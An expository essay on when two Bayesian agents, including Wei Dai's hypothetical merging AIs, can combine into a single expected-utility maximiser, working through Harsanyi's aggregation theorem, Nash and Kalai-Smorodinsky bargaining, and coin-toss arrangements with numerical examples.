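# Merging two Bayesian agents: when the merged agent can stay Bayesian, and what decision rule it needs

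## What it means to merge two Bayesian agents

Merging two Bayesian agents means handing everything they own to one new agent that will act for both. This is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, argued that two agents who are rational by the standard theory can agree to create one that is irrational by the same theory. He also argued that they may have no other way to merge, because each rational candidate would be unacceptable to at least one of them. Dai, a cryptographer, had AI systems in mind and posted the argument to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other far-reaching technology. The same problem arises wherever one decision maker has to serve two parties that want or believe different things, and economists and philosophers had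 worked on parts of it for decades before Dai's message.

### What a Bayesian agent is

A Bayesian agent has one probability distribution, which gives how likely it thinks each state of the world is, and one utility function, which gives how much it values each outcome. To judge an act, it takes every outcome the act might have, multiplies the utility of that outcome by its probability, and adds up the products. The total is the act's expected utility, and the agent picks the act for which the total is highest. In symbols, if act f leads to outcome f(s) in state s, then

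U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

A farmer, Ada, can harvest her wheat today or let it ripen for another week. Harvesting today is worth 6 to her whatever the weather does. Waiting is worth 10 if the week stays dry and 0 if it rains. She puts the chance of rain at 30%, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and she decides to wait. An hour later her barometer falls. Ada thinks a fall is 80% likely before a wet week and 20% likely before a dry one, so by Bayes' rule she now puts the chance of rain at (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. The expected utility of waiting drops to about 3.7, so she harvests at once. The 30% was her prior, the probability she held before the observation. The observation changed that probability but not her utilities.

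Utilities like 6 and 10 usually come from a person's choices between lotteries and certain outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares whether she gets the lottery or Bangkok for certain. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That makes it 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales describe her preferences equally well.

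This method doesn't connect one person's utility scale to another's. Two travellers can give identical answers to every question about lotteries even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely thinks it the least bad option. This is a problem for adding two agents' utilities, because multiplying all of one agent's utilities by a hundred changes nobody's preferences, but the plain sum will then almost always match that agent's preferences. A sum of utilities therefore means little until the two agents have agreed on scales and weights, which is part of the bargain.

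### The axioms behind expected utility

An agent could choose by maximising expected utility or by another rule, such as judging each option by its worst possible outcome. The main case for maximising expected utility rests on theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit the expected utility formula exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Leonard Savage proved a similar result in 1954 for agents like Ada, who have to supply the probabilities themselves. Because of these results, one can test a merged agent by its preferences without knowing how it works inside.

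The preferences must first form an ordering, which means they must be complete and transitive. They are complete if the agent can compare any two options. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks C at least as high as B and B at least as high as A, it also ranks C at least as high as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with the option it started with and less money. Completeness has weaker support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to have a view on every pair of options. A merged agent might have no view on a pair that the two original agents rank in opposite ways.

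Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C, provided that C has the same chance in both. Savage's version is the sure-thing principle, which uses states of the world instead of chances. For example, if two acts lead to the same outcome when it rains, the agent can ignore that case when comparing them.

A Bayesian agent never values a lottery above the best of its prizes. If the agent ranks A at least as high as B, then by independence it must keep that ranking when each is mixed half and half with A. The first mixture is A and the second is a coin toss between A and B, so the agent must rank A at least as high as the coin toss. This matters for mergers because two parties who would like to settle a dispute by tossing a coin may want a joint agent that values the toss above either outcome.

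People often break the independence axiom. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the risky one, even though both options changed in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects chose this way. Defenders of the axiom reply that these people are making a mistake, while critics think the choices are reasonable and the axiom is wrong.

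Savage also requires state-independent utility, meaning that the value of an outcome must not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. Lemonade seems to violate this, since it is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The standard fix is to describe the outcome more finely, as "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one on which it drinks lemonade in hot weather while the weather is cold. In a merger, state-independence also restricts how the joint manager can weight each agent's interests. A manager who gave Ada's income more weight in wet years than in dry ones, because Ada had predicted rain, would violate it.

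Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also needs a continuity axiom, which excludes outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. A ranking of options at one moment does not determine how the agent should revise that ranking later, so a merged agent can choose consistently at any given time and still fail to update as a Bayesian would. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai drew attention in November 2009 to a paper by Paolo Ghirardato, who had adapted Savage's axioms to yield both expected utility and Bayesian updating.

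### Three tests for a proposed merger

In a merger, two agents agree to hand their resources to one new agent or to rewrite themselves so that they act as one. The result is the merged agent, and its policy is what it would do in every situation it might face. An agent's fallback is its expected utility, by its own beliefs, if the two do not merge.

Each agent judges a merger by its own beliefs, so whether the merger is acceptable depends on how confident the agents are, as well as on how much there is to share. Suppose two neighbours claim the same field, and each is 70% sure of winning it in court. Each then has a fallback worth 70% of the field, and together the fallbacks exceed the whole field. If the neighbours agree on the odds of a coin, no toss for the whole field can give both as good a chance as they expect in court.

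A policy is Pareto-efficient when no other policy is better for one agent without being worse for the other, with each judging in advance by its own beliefs. Suppose that Ada has wheat, that her neighbour Ben has the only grain store in the valley, and that they are thinking of putting one manager in charge of both. Without a deal each expects 3. The manager could follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Ada expects | Ben expects |
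|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 5 |
| Joint | 7 | 6 |
| Ada first | 9 | 2 |

We can judge a proposed manager on three separate criteria: whether each side expects more from the manager's policy than from its fallback, whether that policy is Pareto-efficient (it leaves no gains unused), and whether the manager's own preferences satisfy the axioms.

The answers can differ. "Ada first" is efficient, since Ada would do worse under either alternative, but Ben will refuse it because he does better with no deal. Both would accept "Cautious", although both would do better under "Joint". Suppose that every manager who satisfies the axioms would follow either "Cautious" or "Ada first", so that only a manager who breaks them would follow "Joint". If Ada and Ben insist on the axioms, Ada gets 2 less and Ben 1 less than under "Joint". They can still merge, because both will sign with the cautious manager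 if no other is available.

Showing that every standard merged agent is inefficient is therefore a weaker result than showing that the parties would refuse them all. Inefficiency gives the parties a reason to prefer a non-standard agent if one is available, but no reason to refuse to merge if none is. Much of the mathematics on the subject concerns efficiency, while Dai's claim was about refusal, and the two are easy to confuse.

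### How Dai arrived at the claim

Dai came to the problem through his own proposal, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), posted to the same list on 16 July 2008. It begins with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm have interests of their own. Dai thought AI systems could have the advantages of a merger without the lasting agency costs. Two AIs would build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, check it once during construction, and transfer all their information and assets to it.

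He concluded from this that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. Minds that could not merge physically might still rewrite themselves to pursue one common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process could stall when only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

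A closing note, addressed to "nit-picking decision theorists", gives the exact rule. The new agent maximises expected utility under a linear combination of the original priors and a linear combination of the original utility functions. For Ada and Ben this means

P = a·P(Ada) + (1 − a)·P(Ben) and u = b·u(Ada) + (1 − b)·u(Ben),

where a and b are numbers between 0 and 1. Such an agent is Bayesian by construction, since it has one probability distribution and one utility function. But multiply the two lines out and the quantity it maximises has four parts: Ada's goals judged by Ada's beliefs, Ben's goals judged by Ben's beliefs, Ada's goals judged by Ben's beliefs, and Ben's goals judged by Ada's. When Ada considers whether to sign, she looks only at her own goals judged by her own beliefs, and Ben does likewise. The two crossed parts matter to neither of them, yet they help to steer the agent.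 If Ada and Ben share the same beliefs, the crossed parts disappear into the others and only the weighting of goals remains.

In July Dai assumed that both sides would want such an agent. He withdrew the assumption on 7 September, writing that he had realised "voluntary mergers do not necessarily preserve Bayesian rationality". He gave one example in which the agents' goals conflict (paperclips against staples) and another in which their beliefs differ (two guesses at the combination of a safe).

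Dai made two claims, which need different kinds of support. One is that two Bayesian agents may be unwilling to merge into any Bayesian agent but willing to merge into a non-Bayesian one. A single sound example would establish this, because the claim is only that such situations exist. The example must show that the parties would not agree to merge into any Bayesian agent, not just the one that averages their priors and utilities, since they are free to design an agent with any probability distribution and any utility function. It must also produce a non-Bayesian agent that both would accept.

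Dai also claimed, tentatively, that the examples seem to suggest "we need an expanded definition of what rationality is". He reasoned that decision theory was developed to explain how individuals decide, whereas an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group, either because it came out of a merger or because its designers built it to benefit many people from the start. His conclusion does not follow from the existence claim alone. It can be rational for two people to sign an agreement even if the arrangement they set up is not a rational agent, just as a sensible contract between two firms is not a decision maker with coherent preferences. To show that the merged agent is rational and not just acceptable, one must argue that the axioms it breaks were never requirements of rationality, or at least not for an agent of this kind.

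Others have since made similar arguments about independence without starting from mergers. Scott Garrabrant, in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, defends a weaker notion of rationality that drops the axiom and lets an agent strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. A later forum essay, *On The Independence Axiom*, argues that an agent without the axiom need not be irrational or exploitable. Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* still describes AIs "merging into coherent unified agents by combining their utility functions", which is close to the July proposal and leaves out the difficulty he had found in September.

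## Merging agents that share the same beliefs

Two agents who share the same beliefs only have to agree on how much weight each one's goals should get. Suppose that Ada and Ben have compared notes and now agree on the probability of rain, and of everything else that matters to the farm. Their manager could follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Ada expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's way | 10 | 0 |
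| Joint | 7 | 6 |
| Ben's way | 0 | 9 |

Without a deal, each agent still expects 3, so "Joint" is the only policy on the list that both would accept. We can determine whether a Bayesian manager would follow it by using a result from half a century before Dai's message.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The result comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a person should judge what is good for society as a whole, but the mathematics applies to any group, including a group of two. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the premises as follows:

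- Each member's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences among lotteries satisfy them too.
- The group respects unanimity (the Pareto condition). If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If at least one member prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

Using lotteries also assumes that the members and the group all use the same probabilities, because a lottery's definition includes its probabilities.

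It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. For Ada and Ben,

W = a·u(Ada) + b·u(Ben) + c,

where a and b are positive. The constant c makes no difference to any choice, so this is the weighted-sum rule. Without the second half of the Pareto condition, a or b could be negative, and the manager might count Ben's gains as losses. Harsanyi pointed out in a note that he needed an extra postulate to exclude this.

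If Ada and Ben are both indifferent between two barns, the manager should be indifferent too. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum essay about an AI built to serve everybody, supports this requirement with a premise that is harder to reject: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI. Suppose everyone is indifferent between barns A and B, but the AI prefers B. The argument also requires two other options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. Everyone will then prefer barn A with a tiny chance of C to barn B with the same tiny chance of D. But if the chance is small enough, the AI's preference for B outweighs any preference it has for C over D, and it picks the package that everyone likes less, which violates the premise.

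A real manager might respect unanimity only approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the group's utility is still close to a weighted sum when violations of the Pareto condition are small.

### Why efficient policies maximise a weighted sum

We can see where the weights come from by drawing each policy as a point, with Ada's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. Besides choosing one of the three policies in the table, the manager can toss a weighted coin before it starts and follow whichever policy comes up. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call this policy mixing. A manager with a one-third chance of following "Joint" and a two-thirds chance of following "Ada's way" gives Ada an expected 9 and Ben an expected 2. By changing the coin's weighting, the manager can reach every point on the straight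 line between two policies. The attainable pairs therefore form a convex set, which means that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The set's outer edge runs from (0, 9) through (7, 6) to (10, 0).

An efficient policy lies on that outer edge. Since the shape has no dents, we can lay a ruler against it at that point so that the whole shape is on one side. The ruler lies along a line on which

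w·(Ada's expected utility) + (1 − w)·(Ben's expected utility)

is constant, and no attainable point gives this sum a higher value. The slope of the ruler tells us w. So for every efficient policy there are weights under which no other policy scores higher. The converse holds as long as both weights are positive. If Ben's weight were zero, the manager might waste something that Ben wanted and that would have cost Ada nothing.

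In the example, where w is Ada's weight, "Ada's way" scores 10w, "Joint" scores 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w, and "Ben's way" scores 9 − 9w. The manager therefore chooses "Joint" whenever w is between 0.30 and about 0.67. This range is wide because the outer edge has a corner at (7, 6). Whether Ada or Ben gets 60% of the weight, the manager makes the same choice. If Ada's weight fell to 0.2, however, the manager would follow "Ben's way". That manager is Bayesian and its policy is efficient, but Ada would refuse to sign because she would get 0 from the deal and expects 3 without it.

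The proof depends on allowing a coin toss. *Complete Class*, a forum essay that derives the weighted sum this way, gives an example with three options worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) to the two parties. Without a coin, (2, 2) counts as efficient because neither of the other options is better for both parties. Yet no weights select it, since it always scores 2 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5.5. With a coin, (2, 2) is no longer efficient, because a fair toss between the other two gives each party an expected 5.5.

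Nothing so far requires Ada and Ben to have the same beliefs, as long as they agree about the coin. Shared beliefs matter at the last step. The ruler gives us a weighted sum of two expected utilities, one for each agent. If both expectations use the same probabilities, we can add first and take the expectation afterwards:

w·E[u(Ada)] + (1 − w)·E[u(Ben)] = E[w·u(Ada) + (1 − w)·u(Ben)].

The right-hand side has one probability distribution and one utility function, so an agent that maximises it is Bayesian. If Ada and Ben used different probabilities, no single expectation E could replace their separate ones, and Critch and Russell show that the fixed weighted sum can then be inefficient.

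### What the weights mean

The parties cannot avoid haggling by giving each of them half the weight, because utility scales are arbitrary and "half the weight" has no fixed meaning. If Ben multiplies all his utilities by ten, the table becomes (10, 0), (7, 60) and (0, 90), and the option selected by equal weights changes from "Joint" to "Ben's way". *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the general point that Harsanyi's theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility function already means something. Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that, under expected utility, nobody can separate a member's weight from that member's utility scale. He also shows that one often can outside expected utility theory.

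One way to fix the scales is to set each party's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights for a given menu using "polar alternatives", which are best for one person and worst for everyone else. "Ada's way" and "Ben's way" are both polar. A manager who is indifferent between them must have 10w = 9(1 − w), so w is about 0.47, which is equivalent to equal weights on the 0-to-1 scales. This weight is well inside the range that selects "Joint".

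The weakness of this method is that the weights depend on which policies are considered. Adding a policy of burning down Ada's farm, worth −90 to her and 0 to Ben, stretches her range from 10 to 100 and reduces her weight from 0.47 to about 0.08, even though nobody would ever choose that policy. The manager then follows "Ben's way". Two parties who had agreed to normalise their utilities would still have to bargain over which policies count as possible.

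*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* tries to avoid comparing utilities by averaging the members' choices. If Ada would choose one thing and Ben another, the planner chooses each with a probability equal to that member's weight. Taken literally, this rule would serve Ada and Ben poorly. With equal weights, the manager would toss a coin between "Ada's way" and "Ben's way", which gives Ada 5 and Ben 4.5 on average, and both would prefer "Joint".

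Much of the literature on Harsanyi concerns a different worry about scales. If someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, their utility for $500 is more than halfway between their utilities for nothing and for $1,000. As Mongin and Pivato explain, Amartya Sen and others objected that this measures the person's attitude to risk, and that we can't infer from it how much good the money does. A sum of such utilities might therefore not be a sum of welfare, in which case Harsanyi would not have vindicated utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" never had a scale precise enough for it to differ from utility. A merger doesn't depend on who is right, because Ada decides whether to sign by looking at her expected utility, and she need not think that it measures how happy she will be.

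### Bargaining over the weights

If the scales don't determine the weights, the parties can bargain instead, starting from the fallback. Nash's *The bargaining problem* proposed that two bargainers should pick the point at which the product of their gains over the fallback is largest. "Joint" gives Ada a gain of 4 and Ben a gain of 3, so the product is 12. Each of the other two policies leaves one party below its fallback, and no mixture has a product above 12, so Nash's solution is "Joint". If Ben multiplies his utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the solution doesn't change.

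Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, start from different axioms and arrive at a different solution. We first work out the most that each party could get while the other still gets its fallback. For Ada this is 8.5, from an even toss between "Joint" and "Ada's way", and for Ben it is about 7.71, from a mixture of "Joint" and "Ben's way". So Ada could gain at most 5.5 over the fallback, and Ben at most about 4.71. The solution gives both the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as big as it can be. Here the fraction is two thirds, which gives Ada 6.67 and Ben 6.14. The manager achieves this by choosing "Joint" with probability 20/21 and "Ben's way" with probability 1/21.

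The difference between the two solutions is larger if "Ben's way" was never possible:

| Solution | All three policies | Without "Ben's way" |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Ada 7, Ben 6 | Ada 7, Ben 6 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Ada 6.67, Ben 6.14 | Ada 7.32, Ben 5.36 |

Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* sets out the assumptions behind each solution. The two solutions share three assumptions. The outcome must leave no gain that both parties could share, it must treat them alike if their positions are alike, and it must not change when somebody rescales a utility function. Nash adds that removing options the parties would not have chosen must not change the result. (Economists call this "independence", but it is unrelated to the independence axiom of expected utility.) Kalai and Smorodinsky instead add that if Ben's options improve while the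 most Ada could hope for stays the same, Ben must not end up with less. No solution can satisfy all five assumptions.

So the parties have to decide whether Ben's claim is stronger because he might have had 9, even though he will almost certainly not get it. Rationality doesn't seem to us to require either answer. Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. If Ada is the better negotiator, or Ben can hide what he wants, they may well settle on a different outcome.

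### Bargaining once or at every decision

Suppose the agents settle on Nash's solution. They could turn it into weights and build a manager who uses those weights from then on, and this manager would be Bayesian, unlike one who applies Nash's formula to every decision.

The weights can be calculated from Ada's and Ben's gains at the chosen point. Near that point, one more unit for Ada raises the product of gains by Ben's gain, and one more unit for Ben raises it by Ada's gain. The weights are therefore in the ratio 3 to 4, which gives Ada about 0.43, inside the range that selects "Joint". The exact weight doesn't matter for the original options, but it would if an unforeseen option appeared. For example, if the manager later found a policy worth 9 to Ada and 4 to Ben, it would stay with "Joint" if Ada's weight were below 0.5 and switch if it were above. It therefore makes sense for the parties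 to write down the weights as well as the policy.

The manager who applies the formula each time can choose a prospect that both people like less. One version of this manager multiplies the two utilities in each outcome and then takes the expected value of the product. In the first of two prospects from Mongin and Pivato, a fair coin gives one person 81 and the other 9, or the reverse, so each expects 45. In the second, it gives them 64 and 25, or the reverse, so each expects 44.5. Both people prefer the first prospect. But with fallbacks of zero, the product is always 729 in the first prospect and 1,600 in the second, so the manager picks the second. Mongin and Pivato get the same reversal by adding the square roots of the utilities instead of multiplying the utilities.

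The other version takes expected utilities first and then multiplies. It never goes against a unanimous preference, but it breaks the independence axiom and can make the manager abandon its plans. Suppose there is an even chance that an old contract forces the manager to follow "Ada's way". If the contract has lapsed, the manager can choose between "Joint" and another policy, "Storage", worth 4 to Ada and 7 to Ben. Before the contract is checked, planning on "Joint" gives expected utilities of 8.5 and 3. Ben gains nothing over his fallback, so the product is 0. Planning on "Storage" gives 7 and 3.5, with a product of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the manager plans on "Storage". If it then learns that the contract has lapsed, "Joint" scores 12 and "Storage" scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the manager switches to "Joint".

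By contrast, a manager with fixed weights makes the same choice before and after the news, because the contract adds the same amount to both plans' scores and cancels out. Bargaining once and then keeping the weights allows a merger of agents with shared beliefs to remain Bayesian.

### Must the group obey expected utility?

Harsanyi thought his assumptions were very weak. Mongin (1994) quotes him as saying that the theorem relies "merely on Pareto-optimality and on the Bayesian rationality postulates". But Harsanyi applied the rationality postulates to the group as well as to its members, and Dai questioned whether two rational agents would want a merged agent that satisfies them. Applying the theorem requires assuming that the merged agent obeys expected utility theory, so we can't use the theorem to show that it should.

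The economist Peter Diamond objected to the same premise in 1967, with an example about fairness and coin tosses. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that whoever judges for society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this takes for granted what those standards are. Mongin and Pivato agree with him on this point, as do we.

A better reply is to drop the premise, because the argument with the ruler doesn't depend on the group's preferences. *Complete Class* and Critch and Russell derive the weights by assuming only that Ada and Ben each maximise expected utility, that the manager can toss a coin at the start, and that the parties want an efficient policy. So if Ada and Ben share the same beliefs and settle on any efficient policy, for whatever reason, that policy is optimal for some Bayesian manager.

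The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shows a limit of this reply. The only weight that fits it is w = 0.30, where "Joint" and "Ben's way" both score 6.3. The manager is indifferent between them and every mixture of them, so it has no reason to toss the coin with 20 chances in 21 and could just as well follow "Ben's way" for certain, leaving Ada with 0. Ada and Ben would have to toss the coin themselves before the manager takes over, or bind the manager to the result. At a corner such as (7, 6), neither step is needed, because a manager with w = 0.43 strictly prefers "Joint" to every other option.

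## When only one of the two goals can be reached

Some pairs of agents have no compromise like "Joint". In Dai's first example, one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. The paperclip AI gets 1 util (unit of utility) if at least 60% of the universe within its reach becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The staple AI gets 1 util if at least 60% becomes staples. At most one of them can succeed, since the two shares would add up to more than the whole. Both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war, so each may gain from an agreement.

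Dividing the universe equally doesn't help, because a half share is worth nothing to either AI. The winner can't compensate the loser either, because once 60% of the universe has become paperclips, at most 40% remains, and the staple AI has no use for it.

Dai gave no probabilities of success, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose an agent with both AIs' resources would have a 0.95 chance of success if it pursued the paperclip goal, or a 0.90 chance if it pursued the staple goal. Both AIs agree on these figures. Without a merger, each has a 0.3 chance of reaching its own goal.

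| Arrangement | Paperclip AI expects | Staple AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Merged agent with equal weights | 0.95 | 0 |
| Fair coin decides the goal | 0.475 | 0.45 |

A merged agent that gives both goals equal weight will make paperclips, because 0.95 is more than 0.90. The staple AI can predict this, so it will refuse to merge. Tossing a fair coin to choose the goal gives each AI at least 1.5 times its fallback, so both would accept it.

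Whether the weaker side should insist on a chance of success close to 50%, as Dai wrote, depends on the fallbacks. With fallbacks of 0.3, both AIs would accept any coin that gives paperclips a chance of between about 32% and 67%. If war were less destructive and each AI had a fallback of 0.44, the range would shrink to between about 46% and 51%. If each fallback were above about 0.46, no coin would satisfy both AIs.

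The difficulty also depends on the 60% threshold. Suppose instead that each AI's utility were the square root of its share of the universe, and that the merged agent could divide the universe freely. An even split would give each AI a utility of about 0.71, while a coin toss for the whole universe would give each an expected utility of 0.5. A merged agent with equal weights would strictly prefer the even split, so the AIs could build that agent. The difficulty arises when the outer edge of the attainable pairs of expected utilities is a straight line and only a coin toss can reach the points between its ends.

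### Why no Bayesian agent prefers the coin

The staple AI might ask for more weight. If w is the weight on paperclips, making paperclips scores 0.95w and making staples scores 0.90(1 − w). The two scores are equal when w is about 0.486, which leaves about 0.514 for staples. The merged agent makes only paperclips if w is higher than this, and only staples if it is lower.

At exactly 0.486, each goal scores about 0.462, and so does every coin toss between them. As with Ada and Ben's manager under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the agent may toss the coin but has no reason to. The staple AI's entire gain from the merger would therefore depend on how the agent breaks the tie. If the agent learned that the chance of success with paperclips was 0.951, it would no longer toss the coin.

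No other utility function solves this, because a Bayesian agent values a fair toss at the average value of its two prizes, which is never more than the value of the better one. With equal weights, paperclips score 0.475, staples 0.45 and the toss 0.4625, so tossing scores 0.0125 less than choosing paperclips.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) applies the same reasoning to an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under Nash's solution, the arbitrator tosses a coin, but no expected-utility maximiser would strictly prefer the toss to both direct allocations. Peitler therefore looks for a solution that an expected-utility maximiser could follow. The resulting rule sets each party's utility to 0 at its fallback and 1 at its best result, counting only results that leave neither party below its fallback, and then maximises the sum of the two utilities.

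This rule gives a score of exactly 1 to every coin that both AIs would accept, even one that leaves the staple AI with no more than its fallback. Peitler allows a separate rule for breaking such ties after applying the main principles. This may be enough for an arbitrator, but the AIs would need to write the tie-breaking rule into their agreement, because it determines how they share the gain.

The averaging argument assumes that paperclips are worth the same to the merged agent however the coin lands. We could instead design an agent that values only paperclips if the coin lands heads and only staples if it lands tails. This agent strictly prefers to obey the coin. It also maximises expected utility, but its utility function depends on the state of the world, which Savage's axioms don't allow.

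### Tossing the coin before building the agent

The AIs could toss the coin themselves, as readers suggested in forum comments on *Complete Class* and on a later essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They would first hand over their resources, then toss a coin they both trust and build an ordinary maximiser whose only goal is paperclips if the coin lands heads and staples if it lands tails. The merged agent is Bayesian either way, and before the toss the AIs' expected utilities are 0.475 and 0.45.

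We think the paperclip example does not support Dai's claim, because the AIs agree to a procedure that is certain to produce a Bayesian agent. Neither AI has to prefer the toss to both goals. The paperclip AI likes paperclips best, then the toss, then staples, and the staple AI has the opposite order. Together they choose the toss over either goal, but before the merger they are not a single agent, so we have no reason to expect their joint choices to satisfy the axioms.

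The paperclip example would still work if the AIs had to specify the merged agent in full before tossing a coin, and that agent then had to toss it. But nothing in Dai's description prevents the AIs from tossing first. His other example, about the safe, concerns a difference in beliefs, so a reply to the paperclip example doesn't automatically apply to it.

The AIs should give up their resources before they toss a coin. If they toss first, the loser expects 0 from the agreement and 0.3 from a fight, so it has a reason to back out.

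### Merging before the odds are known

Dai included the condition that the AIs know the success chances before they merge. Without it, equal weights may be acceptable to both. Suppose the AIs know that one goal has a 0.9 chance of success and the other 0.6, but not which is which, and they consider both possibilities equally likely. They also know they will find out before work has to start. A merged agent with equal weights will wait to find out and then pursue the easier goal. Each AI has an even chance that its own goal is the easier one, so before merging it expects its goal to be achieved with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

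A coin toss is worse for both AIs than pursuing whichever goal is easier. The coin gives each AI an even chance of having its goal selected, but the selected goal is equally likely to be the easy one or the hard one, so each AI's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Pursuing the easier goal also gives each AI an even chance, because neither knows in advance whose goal that will be, and it always selects the goal that is more likely to succeed. A Bayesian merged agent therefore strictly prefers to pursue the easier goal.

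If the AIs wait for the news before they negotiate, they lose this advantage. Suppose paperclips turn out to be the easier goal. The staple AI will reject equal weights, and even a fair coin gives it only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is no better than its fallback. They might settle on a coin that gives staples a 60% chance, so that each AI expects 0.36. By symmetry, they would expect the same if staples had turned out to be easier. Before the news arrives, each AI therefore expects 0.09 less if they wait to negotiate.

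Often the best arrangement combines weights with a coin. Suppose the AIs think there is a three-quarters chance that paperclips are the easier goal. We can compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Paperclip AI expects | Staple AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Fair coin between the two goals | 0.4125 | 0.3375 |
| Equal weights with chance ¾, always staples with chance ¼ | 0.506 | 0.3375 |

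The staple AI rejects equal weights because it would do better without a merger. It would accept the fair coin toss between the two goals, but the last arrangement is just as good for it and much better for the paperclip AI. So the AIs should toss a coin to choose between two complete agents, one of which can still respond to news. If they toss a coin to choose the goal itself, they sometimes commit to the harder goal needlessly.

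### Valuing the coin itself

The AIs could also build an agent that strictly prefers the toss. Economists have debated such preferences since 1967, when Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, illustrates the objection with two people who have equally strong claims to one kidney. Harsanyi's theory implies that giving the kidney to either person is just as good as tossing a coin. Diamond thought that the toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

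The argument for indifference is that a coin toss and a direct gift lead to equally good outcomes in every state of the world, so they must be equally good overall. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one person gets the kidney, which is as good as if the other had got it. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, reply that this argument considers only who gets the kidney and ignores the chances that people had of getting it. A direct gift gives one person a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0, whereas a toss gives each a chance of ½.

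Bradley and Stefánsson also describe a decision maker who can either give a good to one person or toss a coin to decide which of two other people gets it, in which case the good loses a little of its value. The toss is fairer because it spreads the chances more evenly, but the outcome is slightly worse however the coin lands. A merged agent would make a similar sacrifice if it tossed a coin to choose between paperclips and staples. On heads it would pursue the same goal as it would have without the toss, and on tails it would pursue a goal that is less likely to succeed.

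Fleurbaey observes in *Assessing risky social situations* that adding a concern for equality to Harsanyi's framework means choosing between the group's rationality and the Pareto principle. Diamond's approach keeps the Pareto principle, applied to people's prospects before the outcome is known, and the parties to a merger also prioritize this principle.

But the usual reason for valuing the toss doesn't apply to the two AIs. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much to a person as getting it for certain. An AI that maximises expected utility, such as the staple AI, values a 50% chance of 1 util at exactly half a util.

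Peitler is unpersuaded by Diamond's objection and gives three other explanations of why a coin seems attractive:

- People may care about the procedure. Someone may mind losing less after a public toss than after a decision against them. We can remove this effect by imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret.
- A coin is an obvious way to break a tie.
- A coin prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend.

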